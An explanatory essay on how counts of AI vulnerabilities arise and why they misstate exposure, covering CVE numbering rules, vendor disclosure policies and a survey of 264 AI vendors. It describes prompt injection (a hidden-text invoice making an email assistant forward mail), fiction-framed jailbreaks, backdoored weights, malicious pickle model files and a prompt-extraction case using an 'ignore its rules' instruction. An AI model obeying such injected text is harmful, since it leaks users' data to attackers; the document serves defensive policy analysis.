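# Why counts of AI vulnerabilities may misstate real exposure

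## How a weakness becomes a number, and what exposure means

A vulnerability count is the number of security flaws that people have found, reported and entered in a public list. Governments, companies and the press quote these counts for artificial intelligence (AI), as they do for other software, usually as a sign of how much danger there is. The lists began with ordinary programs, where a flaw is a mistake in a particular piece of code and the vendor removes it with a patch. Much of what goes wrong with AI models is different, because a model can do something harmful even when all the code around it works as its programmers intended.

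"AI vulnerability" also has two meanings that are easy to mix up. It can mean a flaw in an AI product, or a flaw that an AI tool helped find in another product, such as a browser or router. If AI tools find a thousand old bugs in browsers, those bugs are not evidence about the safety of AI products.

### The basic terms

An invented email assistant can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It is built on a language model, reads its user's messages and can send replies.

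A weakness is a property of a system that someone could exploit to cause harm, whether or not anyone has recorded it. For example, the code in the assistant's web server might have a flaw that sends a user's mail to anyone who guesses the account number. The model might also follow commands in incoming mail, which is a behavioural weakness because it comes from how the trained model responds to inputs.

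An attacker can exploit a weakness in an AI email assistant by sending an invoice with white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the last ten messages. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its input as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for a phishing email presented as a scene from a novel. Testers who try the invoice trick 200 times and succeed 30 times would report an attack success rate of 15%, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants. If the assistant actually forwards somebody's medical letters to a stranger, that is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, though each incident database sets its own definition.

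"Vulnerability" is a narrower word. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program maintains the main public list of software flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) reserve the term for an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means outsiders can read data, alter it or stop the service. The account-number flaw clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the model's tendency to follow hidden text qualifies, and it enters the count only if it does.

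A vendor's disclosure policy is its published rules on which reports it accepts, how it handles them and whether it pays for them. The assistant's maker, for example, might pay for reports of server bugs but send complaints about the model to a feedback form. A silent fix is a repair made without a public advisory, a CVE identifier or notice to affected users. The maker would be making one if it retrained the model so that the invoice trick stopped working and told nobody.

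Exposure is the harm users can expect from a system's weaknesses, given how widely the system is deployed, what it can reach, who attacks it and what defences are in place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people use the assistant, attackers send the invoice to one in 10,000 of them each year, the trick works half the time, and each victim loses $200. Expected harm is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × $200, or $10,000 a year. If the assistant can also make payments, so that each victim loses $5,000, exposure rises to $250,000 a year while the number of weaknesses stays at one. Adding a confirmation screen that stops nine attacks in ten reduces exposure to $25,000 a year without removing the weakness. A laboratory tool with thirty weaknesses, four users and no attackers would have almost no exposure.

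### Who keeps the lists

The CVE Program was created to give vulnerabilities common names. A CVE identifier is a public number for one disclosed vulnerability, so that, according to the program's glossary, different parties know they are talking about the same thing. For example, CVE-2004-2761 concerns a cryptographic algorithm that became insecure as computers grew faster. The CVE record is the short entry for that number. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, it contains the number, a brief description and references to reports or advisories.

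CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. A CNA can be a research group, a national response team or a company that pays for bug reports, but many are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. One of the programme's model wordings for a CNA's remit is "Supplier X's products only". According to the CVE Program, a board above the CNAs sets direction and the MITRE Corporation runs the infrastructure. The agency in charge is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the US government has always been the only funder, and Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that the contract nearly ended in 2025. By mid-September 2026 the year's new CVEs had passed 67,000, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reports a forecast of 96,000 by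 the end of December. Those figures cover all kinds of software and hardware.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes every CVE record. Until April 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, aimed to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each one. NIST (2026) explained that it dropped this goal because submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025, and it could not keep up even when it completed nearly 42,000 entries, its highest annual total. Records outside its priority groups still appear in the NVD, but NIST does not schedule them for immediate work. Counts that filter the NVD by product or severity can therefore miss records, unless the CNA supplied the missing details.

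The severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its fixed attributes. FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns CVSS. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD)'s *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The NVD supplies the base score, which describes innate characteristics of the flaw, so a bug gets the same score in a program with ten users as in one with ten million.

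The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead gives each CVE a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days, so a score of 0.02 means a 2% chance. Empirical Security, the firm that trains the model, argues in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that a company that fixed everything scoring 7.0 or more on CVSS would have to fix over half of all published vulnerabilities, although attackers use only a small fraction of them. The firm has a product to promote, but the arithmetic is not controversial.

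CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) lists flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. CISA uses it to tell US government agencies what to repair, usually within two weeks. To be listed, a flaw must also have a CVE identifier, be relevant to government or critical-infrastructure systems, and have an available remedy (Mell and Spring, 2025, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*). EPSS also scores only CVEs, so if the email assistant's prompt injection never gets an identifier, it gets no EPSS score and no KEV entry, even if criminals use it every day.

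### The chain from weakness to count

A vulnerability total is the number of weaknesses recorded in one database on one day. People also read it as the number of weaknesses that exist, which nobody knows for any large system, and as a measure of how much harm users can expect. Most readers care about the harm, but that depends on the users, attackers and defences in the exposure example, and the total doesn't account for any of them.

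What separates existing weaknesses from recorded ones is a series of human decisions. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, laid out the sequence from the inside. Steve Christey worked at MITRE and Brian Martin ran the content of the rival Open Source Vulnerability Database, and both were, in their words, "sick of hearing about research" that misused their data. A researcher picks a product and examines it with particular skills and tools. Having found something, the researcher may or may not involve the vendor, and may or may not publish. The database's staff may or may not notice the publication, and add it only if it meets their criteria. For present purposes the sequence reduces to a product:

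recorded count = weaknesses × share found × share reported × share accepted × share given an identifier

Each share applies to whatever survived the step before it. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | Share | Weaknesses left | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | | 1,000 | |
| Found | 0.4 | 400 | Researchers, by what they examine and how |
| Reported | 0.5 | 200 | The finder, who may keep quiet |
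| Accepted | 0.5 | 100 | The vendor, under its disclosure policy |
| Given an identifier | 0.3 | 30 | The CNA, often the same vendor |

If the CNA becomes more generous and the last share goes from 0.3 to 0.6, the count doubles to 60. A newspaper could truthfully report that vulnerabilities in the product had doubled. Yet the product still has its 1,000 weaknesses and the same users, attackers and defences, so exposure has not changed. Similarly, a vendor that stops assigning identifiers brings its count to zero without fixing anything. Publishing the records can change exposure afterwards, since customers may patch and attackers may read them, but we would need more facts to know whether exposure rises or falls.

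Because the shares multiply, small changes in them compound. If each of the four rises by a tenth, the count goes from 30 to about 44, a rise of 46%, even though there are no new weaknesses. A reader also can't work out the number of weaknesses from the count alone. A count of 30 could come from 100 weaknesses of which 30% get through, 1,000 of which 3% do, or 10,000 of which 0.3% do. The vendor could publish how many reports came in and what became of them, but nobody can count the flaws that finders kept to themselves.

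The formula simplifies the process. Some researchers publish without asking the vendor, and under the CVE Program's rules another CNA can sometimes assign a CVE ID to a public flaw that the vendor's own CNA declined. Still, each share in the formula depends on decisions by identifiable people, so a reader can ask about it.

### Four biases in vulnerability statistics

Christey and Martin sorted the distortions into four classes. One is selection bias, which concerns what gets looked at. In August 2008, a single researcher using rudimentary methods searched for symlink flaws, in which an attacker tricks a program into touching the wrong file, and caused a spike that stood out against ten years of data. On a chart, that spike would look like an industry-wide increase in symlink flaws. Selection bias also affects databases, because their staff can monitor only some of the places where people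 publish vulnerabilities.

Publication bias comes from what finders and databases choose to release. One prominent researcher of industrial control systems had published many flaws, but began keeping the details private to give his new business a competitive advantage. A fall in published flaws after such a decision would look like an improvement in security.

Christey and Martin coined the term abstraction bias for the way databases split and merge flaws. The same ten flaws may get one identifier in one database and ten in another. They considered this the most common source of trouble for analysts, few of whom know that the unit of counting varies. The CVE Program's current rules depend on whether engineers could fix two flaws independently, and a CNA in doubt is supposed to assign a single identifier. This convention is sensible for code but gives less guidance for a model, where one round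 of retraining may stop a hundred different jailbreaks or only some of them.

Measurement bias is error in verifying, describing or scoring a flaw. It raises severity scores when information is scarce, because the NVD's staff assume the worst about details that a vendor withholds. A flaw published with no details gets 10.0, the top of the scale. A vendor that says little can therefore get high scores, and a chart of "critical" flaws may partly reflect how little vendors disclose.

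Dark Reading (2013) collected published vulnerability totals for 2012, which differed widely by source. Sourcefire and Symantec, both working from the NVD, reported 5,281 and 5,291. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, which used its own sources, reported 8,137. Martin's database, which sought out additional reports, had 9,184, or 74% more than Sourcefire's figure. Stefan Frei, research director at the testing firm NSS Labs, told Dark Reading that overall trends should hold up as long as the analyst sticks to one source. That is true if the shares in the chain stay constant. Using one source consistently removes the differences between databases, but it would not have removed the symlink spike, and it does not help when researchers acquire much better tools halfway through the series.

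### How a total overstates exposure

The gaps described so far make the count smaller than the number of weaknesses, but other problems make it larger than the danger warrants. The most obvious is duplication. Christey and Martin noted that vendors sometimes disclose one flaw several times because several of their products bundle the same outside component. A careless tally counts each disclosure as a separate flaw. The CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July 2026 forum on AI-assisted discovery, for which more than 700 people registered, record complaints about duplicate reports, false positives and bugs that nobody could meaningfully exploit. Most of that burden falls on the people who sort reports. Such reports need not reach the CVE list, because findings pass through human review first, so counts of reports received are much more vulnerable to inflation than counts of CVE records.

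Some flaws are real, but attackers cannot reach them. A product may contain a library with a dangerous function the product never calls, or it may run on a machine that no outsider can contact. Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable told the forum that defenders need to know whether an attacker can reach a flaw in their own environment, and that a CVE record alone is not enough to decide which flaw to fix first. The forum produced no figure for how many flaws attackers cannot reach.

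There are only rough figures for how many flaws are never attacked. Mell and Spring cite a study in which only 5% of vulnerabilities had ever been seen exploited. In December 2024 the KEV catalogue held 1,228 entries against some 260,000 CVEs, about 0.5%, and Mell and Spring attribute the gap between the two percentages to CISA's narrower remit. Both percentages are minimums, because some attacks go undetected, and both cover CVEs of every kind, not AI products specifically. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, another security firm, warned the forum that a minor flaw can become significant when an attacker chains it with others, so dismissing unattacked flaws one at a time is riskier than it looks.

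In the invented example, suppose six of the 30 recorded flaws receive a second record by mistake, and four more records describe bugs that no attacker could use. The published total is then 40. A given customer's installation never runs the code behind 12 of the 30 real flaws, which leaves 18. If attackers ever use one in twenty of those, about one of the 40 records describes a flaw that endangers that customer. Another 970 weaknesses have no record, and the customer cannot know which of them the vendor has silently fixed.

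## Deciding whether a model's behaviour qualifies for a CVE identifier

Accepting a report and assigning it an identifier both depend on whether a CNA considers the reported problem a vulnerability. This is usually easy to decide for a bug in a web server, but two careful people can apply the same rules to a model's behaviour and disagree. The same behaviour may therefore be counted or left out, depending on the CNA's decision.

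CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) work from the CVE Program's Operational Rules, currently version 4.2.0, which took effect on 25 August 2026. Some rule numbers have changed since version 4.0 of 2024. In older articles, rule 4.1.7 is the rule on detection bypass, which is now 4.1.6. The current rule 4.1.7 concerns malicious code. Rule changes do not apply to existing records, so a count covering 2025 and 2026 mixes records that CNAs made under three versions of the rules.

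### The rules in order

A CNA first has to determine whether a vulnerability exists. The first half of the definition covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half covers "conditions or behaviors" that let someone break a security policy, whether that policy is stated or only implied. The rules don't specify whether the second half widens the first or only restates it. This rarely matters for ordinary code, but it matters a lot for a chatbot that writes a phishing email on request, because the chatbot has broken its developer's policy without revealing, altering or blocking access to anyone's data. The CNA has to judge whether that policy is a security policy.

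Under rule 4.1.2, which narrows the definition further, a behaviour with no security impact should not count. The examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and "another violation of security policy". Because of the last example, deciding whether a behaviour has a security impact can again require deciding whether it violates a security policy.

Under 4.1.6, getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or blocking attacks should not count either. Antivirus software, for example, always misses some malware, and a CVE identifier for every missed sample would overwhelm the list. The 2024 wording made an exception for a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern but fails to do so. The 2026 wording instead makes exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in a vendor's implementation.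 This probably helps vendors of jailbroken models a little, since the rule no longer mentions their claims. But both versions give their exceptions only as examples, so a CNA could still consider a vendor's claims.

In the rules, "must" means mandatory, "should" means recommended and "may" means discretionary. Most of the rules that matter for models are recommendations, but under rule 4.2.3 a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence, machine learning or cloud services. A CNA therefore can't reject a report just because the flaw is in a model, but it can reject it for another reason, even one that applies to nearly every model.

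If a CNA has made a good-faith effort and still can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning an identifier so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This raises counts, but only when the CNA admits it is unsure. A CNA that has determined that a vulnerability exists should assign an identifier if the product is within its remit and the flaw is public or soon will be, and under rule 4.2.7 this applies whether or not a fix exists.

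### When the vendor says no

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Suppose the maker of the invented email assistant is a CNA and tells a researcher that the invoice trick is not a vulnerability. The next step depends on whether the trick is public.

If a suspected vulnerability is public and the vendor refuses to assign an identifier, the researcher can go to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The researcher can also do this if the vendor has announced in advance that it will not assign one, or does not answer within 72 hours. The Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must, within 72 hours of learning of the refusal, direct another CNA to assign an identifier. That can be a CNA of last resort, which covers products outside every other CNA's remit.

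If the trick is still private, the researcher has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure. Version 4.2.0 of the program's rules added a shorter route for cases where the vendor agrees that a flaw is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign it an identifier. The party requesting the identifier may then assign one itself, if it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with a suitable remit, or ask a CNA of last resort. A researcher whose vendor denies that there is any vulnerability can't use this route, and so has some reason to publish the trick.

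The process can take much longer than 72 hours. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) discussed a dispute in which a vendor did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case and eventually published the record itself. According to the minutes, which do not name the parties or describe the flaw, the 72-hour period for assignment should begin only once somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists. On that reading, there is no deadline for making that determination, which is the step people disagree about. The Board accepted that ambiguous language had caused confusion, but the 72-hour rule has the same wording in version 4.2.0 as in version 4.0.

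Sometimes a flaw has no identifier because several CNAs each say another should assign it, even though none has formally refused. The CVE Board (2025) heard in November 2025 about Dibs, an experimental channel for prominent public flaws in this position. Dibs had coordinated more than ten such cases by then. AI products seem especially prone to this problem, since one company may have trained the model, another written the framework that runs it, and a third built the application.

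### Five cases

The rules give clearer answers for some AI problems than for others.

A jailbreak that produces a phishing email gives the attacker text but no access. Trained refusals also resemble the imperfect defences in 4.1.6, since they usually work but sometimes fail. A CNA therefore has good reason to decline to assign an identifier, although doing so means judging that a content policy is not a security policy and that refusal training is a kind of detection or mitigation. If the same technique makes a coding agent run a command that its operator had forbidden, the attacker has gained access, and the CNA has good reason to assign an identifier.

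A prompt injection that leaks a user's data is much easier to classify, because the definition of a vulnerability includes loss of confidentiality. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection against GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, to extract the contents of a private issue, which is an entry in a project's task tracker. The record lists the affected GitLab releases, as it would for any other bug. It is hard to deny that this is a vulnerability, though a CNA could still hesitate over whether to blame the application or the model inside it.

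Memorised training data is harder to classify. Models can sometimes reproduce passages of it, and an attacker who finds the right prompt might extract somebody's phone number. The attacker gains little if the number came from a public web page, but if a hospital trained the model on patients' letters, the attacker is reading something the hospital meant to keep private, which is clearly a loss of confidentiality. The CVE definition of a vulnerability doesn't exempt products that are working as designed. However, a CNA needs reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists, which is hard to provide because models also invent plausible phone numbers and often only the vendor can check the output against the training data.

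Backdoored weights contain a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model and that appears only when the input includes a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Under 4.1.8, a CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, but under 4.1.7 it must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. A CNA may therefore assign an identifier to a tampered copy of a well-known model, but it doesn't have to. The rules are less clear about a model that an attacker trained from scratch and uploaded under a new name, because the attacker did not modify a legitimate product.

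A model file that runs code when loaded is the case closest to ordinary software. Some formats for saving models, including Python's pickle, can hold instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file, so an attacker who gets someone to load a malicious model may take over the machine. A program that opens such files without restrictions can have a vulnerability, but the file itself is malicious code. The decision is harder when the program's manual warns users not to load files from strangers. Under rule 4.1.3, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but a CNA may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented.

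### NVIDIA's argument against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that individual models should almost never receive CVE identifiers. A model's weights are a static file of parameters that does nothing until a framework loads it and an application passes it inputs. According to NVIDIA, most proposals for model CVEs describe a flaw in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical tendency such as memorisation. The company would assign identifiers to the software flaws and handle most of the rest by other means.

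NVIDIA proposes two tests. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases, because any model that outsiders can query without restriction is open to the same families of attack. It compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the commands along.

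By this argument, when a model file runs code, the flaw is in the framework that loads it. A jailbreak is the application's failure to detect or limit hostile queries, and a model that reveals memorised data is behaving as expected. The exception among the five cases is deliberate poisoning of the training data. NVIDIA accepts that a backdoored model may deserve an identifier, because the compromise is reproducible and sits in a specific, trackable file, though it thinks checking where data and models come from is often better.

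A CVE record should help people decide what software to update. A record stating only that language models can be jailbroken would give a system administrator nothing to install. The GitLab record is useful because it identifies GitLab as the product and lists the affected versions.

The argument is weaker as a reading of the rules. NVIDIA summarises the definition as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and leaves out the half about "conditions or behaviors". A model's tendency to obey hidden text is a behaviour, and it clearly violates an implicit security policy by letting strangers give orders to someone else's assistant.

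NVIDIA also says that CVEs exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, but CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. The flaw also doesn't have to be unique to one product. For example, CVE-2004-2761 concerns MD5, an outdated algorithm that a great many products used.

The treatment of memorised data also has a technical problem. NVIDIA suggests differential privacy as one system-level remedy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. In machine learning, engineers usually add that noise during training, which changes the model's weights. If fixing the flaw means changing the model, it's hard to argue that the flaw was entirely outside the model.

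The other reply is that people need a name for a problem they share. Jonathan Spring and colleagues made a version of this case in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), before chatbots were in wide use. As a thought experiment, they considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning algorithms and individual trained models received CVE identifiers. They worked through the stages of handling a vulnerability, from discovery and report intake to disclosure and response. Academic researchers already knew a great deal about flaws in the algorithms but had no clear line of communication to the people who ran systems built on them. Spring and colleagues thought identifiers could help create one.

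That benefit does not depend on a patch. A hospital and its software supplier can discuss a known weakness more easily if both can refer to it by number, even if all they can do is limit what the model can reach. But a list full of entries that nobody can act on is harder to use. Whichever side is right, if CNAs follow NVIDIA's approach, the number of recorded vulnerabilities in models will stay near zero however the models behave, so a low count is not evidence that they are safe.

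### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI (2025) is the CNA for its own products and published its CVE assignment policy in November 2025. The policy excludes problems of model behaviour or content, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI directs people to report through separate channels. OpenAI will generally assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, such as a program that users install, but generally not to server-side flaws in systems it runs itself.

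The policy also covers only flaws reported by outsiders, not those found through OpenAI's standard internal security work. The flaw must be exploitable and important. Misconfigurations, informational findings and changes that only add a layer of defence don't qualify.

Suppose a vendor with the same policy as OpenAI receives 100 valid reports from outsiders. Of these, 40 are jailbreaks, 35 concern its servers, 15 are misconfigurations or minor findings, and 10 are important flaws in software that customers install. The vendor would normally assign ten identifiers, even if its own staff found another 50 flaws. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's real proportions may be quite different.

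OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks seems compatible with the rules, because it excludes a kind of problem and not a kind of technology. Its treatment of server-side flaws comes closer to breaking the rules, since a CNA must not base its decision solely on a flaw being in a cloud service. But the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and OpenAI could have another reason not to assign an identifier. Under 4.2.2.2, a CNA should disclose a flaw and assign it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm or if other people need to act or assess their risk. When a vendor repairs its own servers, customers often have nothing to install, so the second condition is less likely to be met, though the flaw could still meet the first.

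The CVE Program requires the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on records whose known affected products exist only as hosted services, so it clearly expects some records of this kind. Someone judging a count of AI vulnerabilities can search for that tag. If a vendor sells mainly hosted models and has almost no tagged records, the low total may reflect its policy on CVE identifiers more than its security.

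A published exclusion isn't necessarily final. It counts as advance notice that the vendor will not assign a CVE identifier, so once a flaw is public, someone can ask a Root to decide. The Root might well agree with the vendor about an ordinary jailbreak, but it would find it harder to agree about a public server-side flaw that exposed users' conversations.

### The working group's playbook

The CVE Program set out to give CNAs more specific guidance. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, a working group of AI and vulnerability specialists formed in August 2024. The group concluded early on that CNAs should judge prompt injections by their effect. Injections that merely get past a detector would generally not qualify, while those that expose personal data or reveal hidden functionality could. This matches how the rules apply to jailbreaks and data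 leaks.

In January 2025, the group was drafting a document on the CVE program's position, and Board members agreed that a blog post should explain the group's findings (CVE Board, 2025). By October, the group had a draft playbook for organisations releasing AI products. Its topics included prompt injection and flaws in loading model files, and the group stressed that most issues arise in applications and not in the models themselves, a view close to NVIDIA's (CVE Board, 2025). Board members were still discussing whether to publish a white paper or a blog post, and wanted more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

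Three weeks later the CVE Program held a workshop for CNAs. Its *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) do not mention the playbook, although participants listed the rules for counting CVEs among the program's most significant problems. The program's notes from its July 2026 forum, which was about flaws that AI tools find in other software, do not mention it either. Version 4.2.0 of the rules does not include the playbook in its list of further documents for CNAs, and it has no separate section on models. In practice, a CNA with a difficult AI case still has to work from the general rules and its own judgement.

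### A category for prompt injection

Progress on classification has been more visible. MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of flaw that may turn up in any product. Prompt injection has had its own number, CWE-1427, since version 4.16, following proposals that outside contributors made in 2023 and 2024.

CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' text from the developer's instructions. Its parent category is CWE-77, command injection, an older class in which a program lets an attacker's text become part of a command. CWE also lists the entry among weaknesses specific to AI technology.

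CWE-1427 covers less than its everyday name, prompt injection, suggests. The CWE guidance says that jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through a third-party source such as a web page, may need different numbers. The invoice with white text is arguably an indirect injection, so two analysts could file the same attack under different classes. A search for CWE-1427 alone would then find only one of the records.

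This entry also shows a weak point in NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection. A programmer can send a database its commands and the user's data separately, so the data is never run as a command. A language model receives both as text, and according to CWE it often has no way to distinguish malicious language from the rest. The application's developer can limit the damage, for example by denying the model access to private files, but has no way to remove the cause that is as reliable as separating commands from data. CWE lists training as a stage at which the weakness can enter, along with the application's design and configuration.

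CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts a copy of the CWE-1427 entry, which listed 29 CVE records that cite it, the most recent from November 2026. That is far fewer than the year's total for CVEs of all kinds, but it isn't a reliable total for prompt injection because CNAs may use other classes or none.

The recent examples vary a good deal. One concerns REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions if a logged-in user told it to ignore its rules. Another concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, where a new release fixed a flaw in a named function in a named file. Both records identify an application, as NVIDIA would want, and the CWE page shows that an outside CNA, not the vendor, assigned both identifiers. The outcome depends heavily on who decides, so extracting the hidden instructions of an assistant that OpenAI hosts would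 probably not lead to an identifier.

### What counts as one flaw

A CNA that has found a vulnerability must also decide whether to count it as one or several. The main test is whether the flaws can be fixed independently. If one bug can occur only when another does, the two should count as one.

This test is hard to apply to a model. Suppose 40 differently worded jailbreaks work against the same model, and 30 stop working after the developer retrains it. There may have been two flaws, one behind the 30 and one behind the other ten, or a single flaw that was only partly repaired. Nobody could have known before the retraining which wordings would go together. The rule for doubtful cases, 4.2.12, favours a single identifier, but when a repair is incomplete, 4.2.8 lets the CNA either keep the old identifier or assign a new one for what remains. Two CNAs could therefore follow the rules and end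 up with different counts, one with a single record and the other with two.

The problem grows when many products share a behaviour. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one identifier. If they don't share the vulnerable code, or the CNA isn't sure, each should get its own. Fifty applications might be built on the same model, but the rules were written for code, and it is debatable whether model weights count as code. Models from different companies may share no weights and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

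Another rule, 4.2.14, covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each application known to use it insecurely must get its own identifier; otherwise, one identifier must cover them all. The number of records for prompt injection therefore depends on whether an application can safely give a language model text from strangers, which is unsettled. A CNA that is unsure whether secure use is possible should number each application separately, whereas one that is unsure whether two flaws are independently fixable should assign a single identifier.

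Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hidden-text trick works on eight separately trained models, and that developers have built 200 vulnerable applications on them.

| How CNAs treat the behaviour | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| It is outside their policies | 0 |
| It is one flaw in a shared technique, as with MD5 | 1 |
| It is a separate flaw in each model | 8 |
| It is a separate flaw in each application | 200 |

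Each row has some support in the rules or in current practice, and users face the same danger in all four. The last figure also depends on how much testing people do, because only applications known to be vulnerable get a record. If researchers had tested 20 of the 200, the count would be 20 and could rise tenfold the next year without any change in the applications.

Anyone producing a count can partly address this by stating what they are counting and grouping records that describe the same underlying behaviour. Readers can check the affected products in a sample of records to see whether they are models, applications or a mixture. Records for a whole class of models will probably remain rare, because a CVE record must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected. Even a single identifier covering every model would have to name a vendor.

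## Whether researchers report what they find

A CNA can only judge weaknesses it knows about. A vendor's policy can lower the share of weaknesses that finders report, because people have little reason to write reports they expect the vendor to reject.

### What a finder weighs

Suppose a graduate student discovers the invoice trick in the invented email assistant. She needs somewhere to report it. The maker may run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, or a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports without paying. It may offer only an email address, or nothing at all. If there are rules, she checks whether they cover prompt injection. If they don't, she could spend days preparing a working demonstration and earn nothing.

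A researcher who finds a trick that works against an AI assistant may care more about credit than money, since a published paper helps her career. She must also consider whether the company could sue her for testing its product, and whether sending a report would limit what she can publish. She could post the trick online, which gives her credit immediately but tells attackers about it at the same time as users. She could also move on to another project without reporting it. The assistant is equally vulnerable in every case, but some of these choices make a public record much less likely.

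### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied what AI companies tell people like this student. They sampled 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm, leaving out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files (a standard place for websites to list where to report flaws), on three bounty platforms and through web searches. Their data run to about August 2025, before Google and OpenAI changed their programmes.

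A search for reporting channels found none for 96 vendors, or 36%. It may have missed a few, but a researcher with a bug to report would probably have missed them too. Another 40% ran bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 vendors offered only a contact address.

Only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Piao and colleagues extracted 422 passages from these policies. Two authors independently coded 100 of the passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One author then coded the rest. The coding looks reliable, but each result is based on very few policies.

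| Type of problem | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it | In scope, where mentioned | Expressly in scope, all 264 vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% | 3.4% |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% | 3.4% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% | 3.8% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% | 1.1% |
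| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% | 0.4% |

The study's summary gives 17% for hallucination, but the count is one policy in seven, or 14%. If a single vendor changed its policy on jailbreaks, the jailbreak share would rise from 27% to 36%. The 71% acceptance rate for reports of prompt injection covers only the 14 vendors, out of 264, that mention it, so it should not be applied to AI vendors in general.

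The last column is a minimum, since a vendor may accept reports of AI vulnerabilities under general wording. For example, the policy of Cursor, a coding tool, does not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code and published an advisory about it.

How a researcher describes a problem seems to affect whether the report is accepted. Every policy that mentions unauthorised access to data accepts reports of it, while most that mention jailbreaks reject them. A researcher whose technique both bypasses a model's refusals and reads someone else's files would do better to describe the file access first.

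Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 vendors they called proactive (17%) acknowledge AI problems and give people some way to report them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29 add AI products or attack types to their ordinary rules, and the remaining eight, including OpenAI at the time, direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 vendors in the silent profile (44%) have not updated their policies for AI.

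The remaining 103 vendors (39%) are labeled "restrictive", which is somewhat misleading. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports, and the other 96 have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Channels were missing at 68% of data science and machine learning platforms but only 8% of model providers. A model provider may therefore have more recorded flaws than a data platform partly because it is easier to contact.

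### Comparison with incidents and research

To see whether policies match the problems that occur, Piao and colleagues linked 47 of the vendors to 320 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the events, but only 5% of vendors accept vulnerability reports about such content.

They also examined 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, although their abstract gives the number as 260. More than half covered technical attacks on models, such as copying them or poisoning their training data. Vendors' policies also emphasize technical attacks but were slow to cover them. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor declared such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

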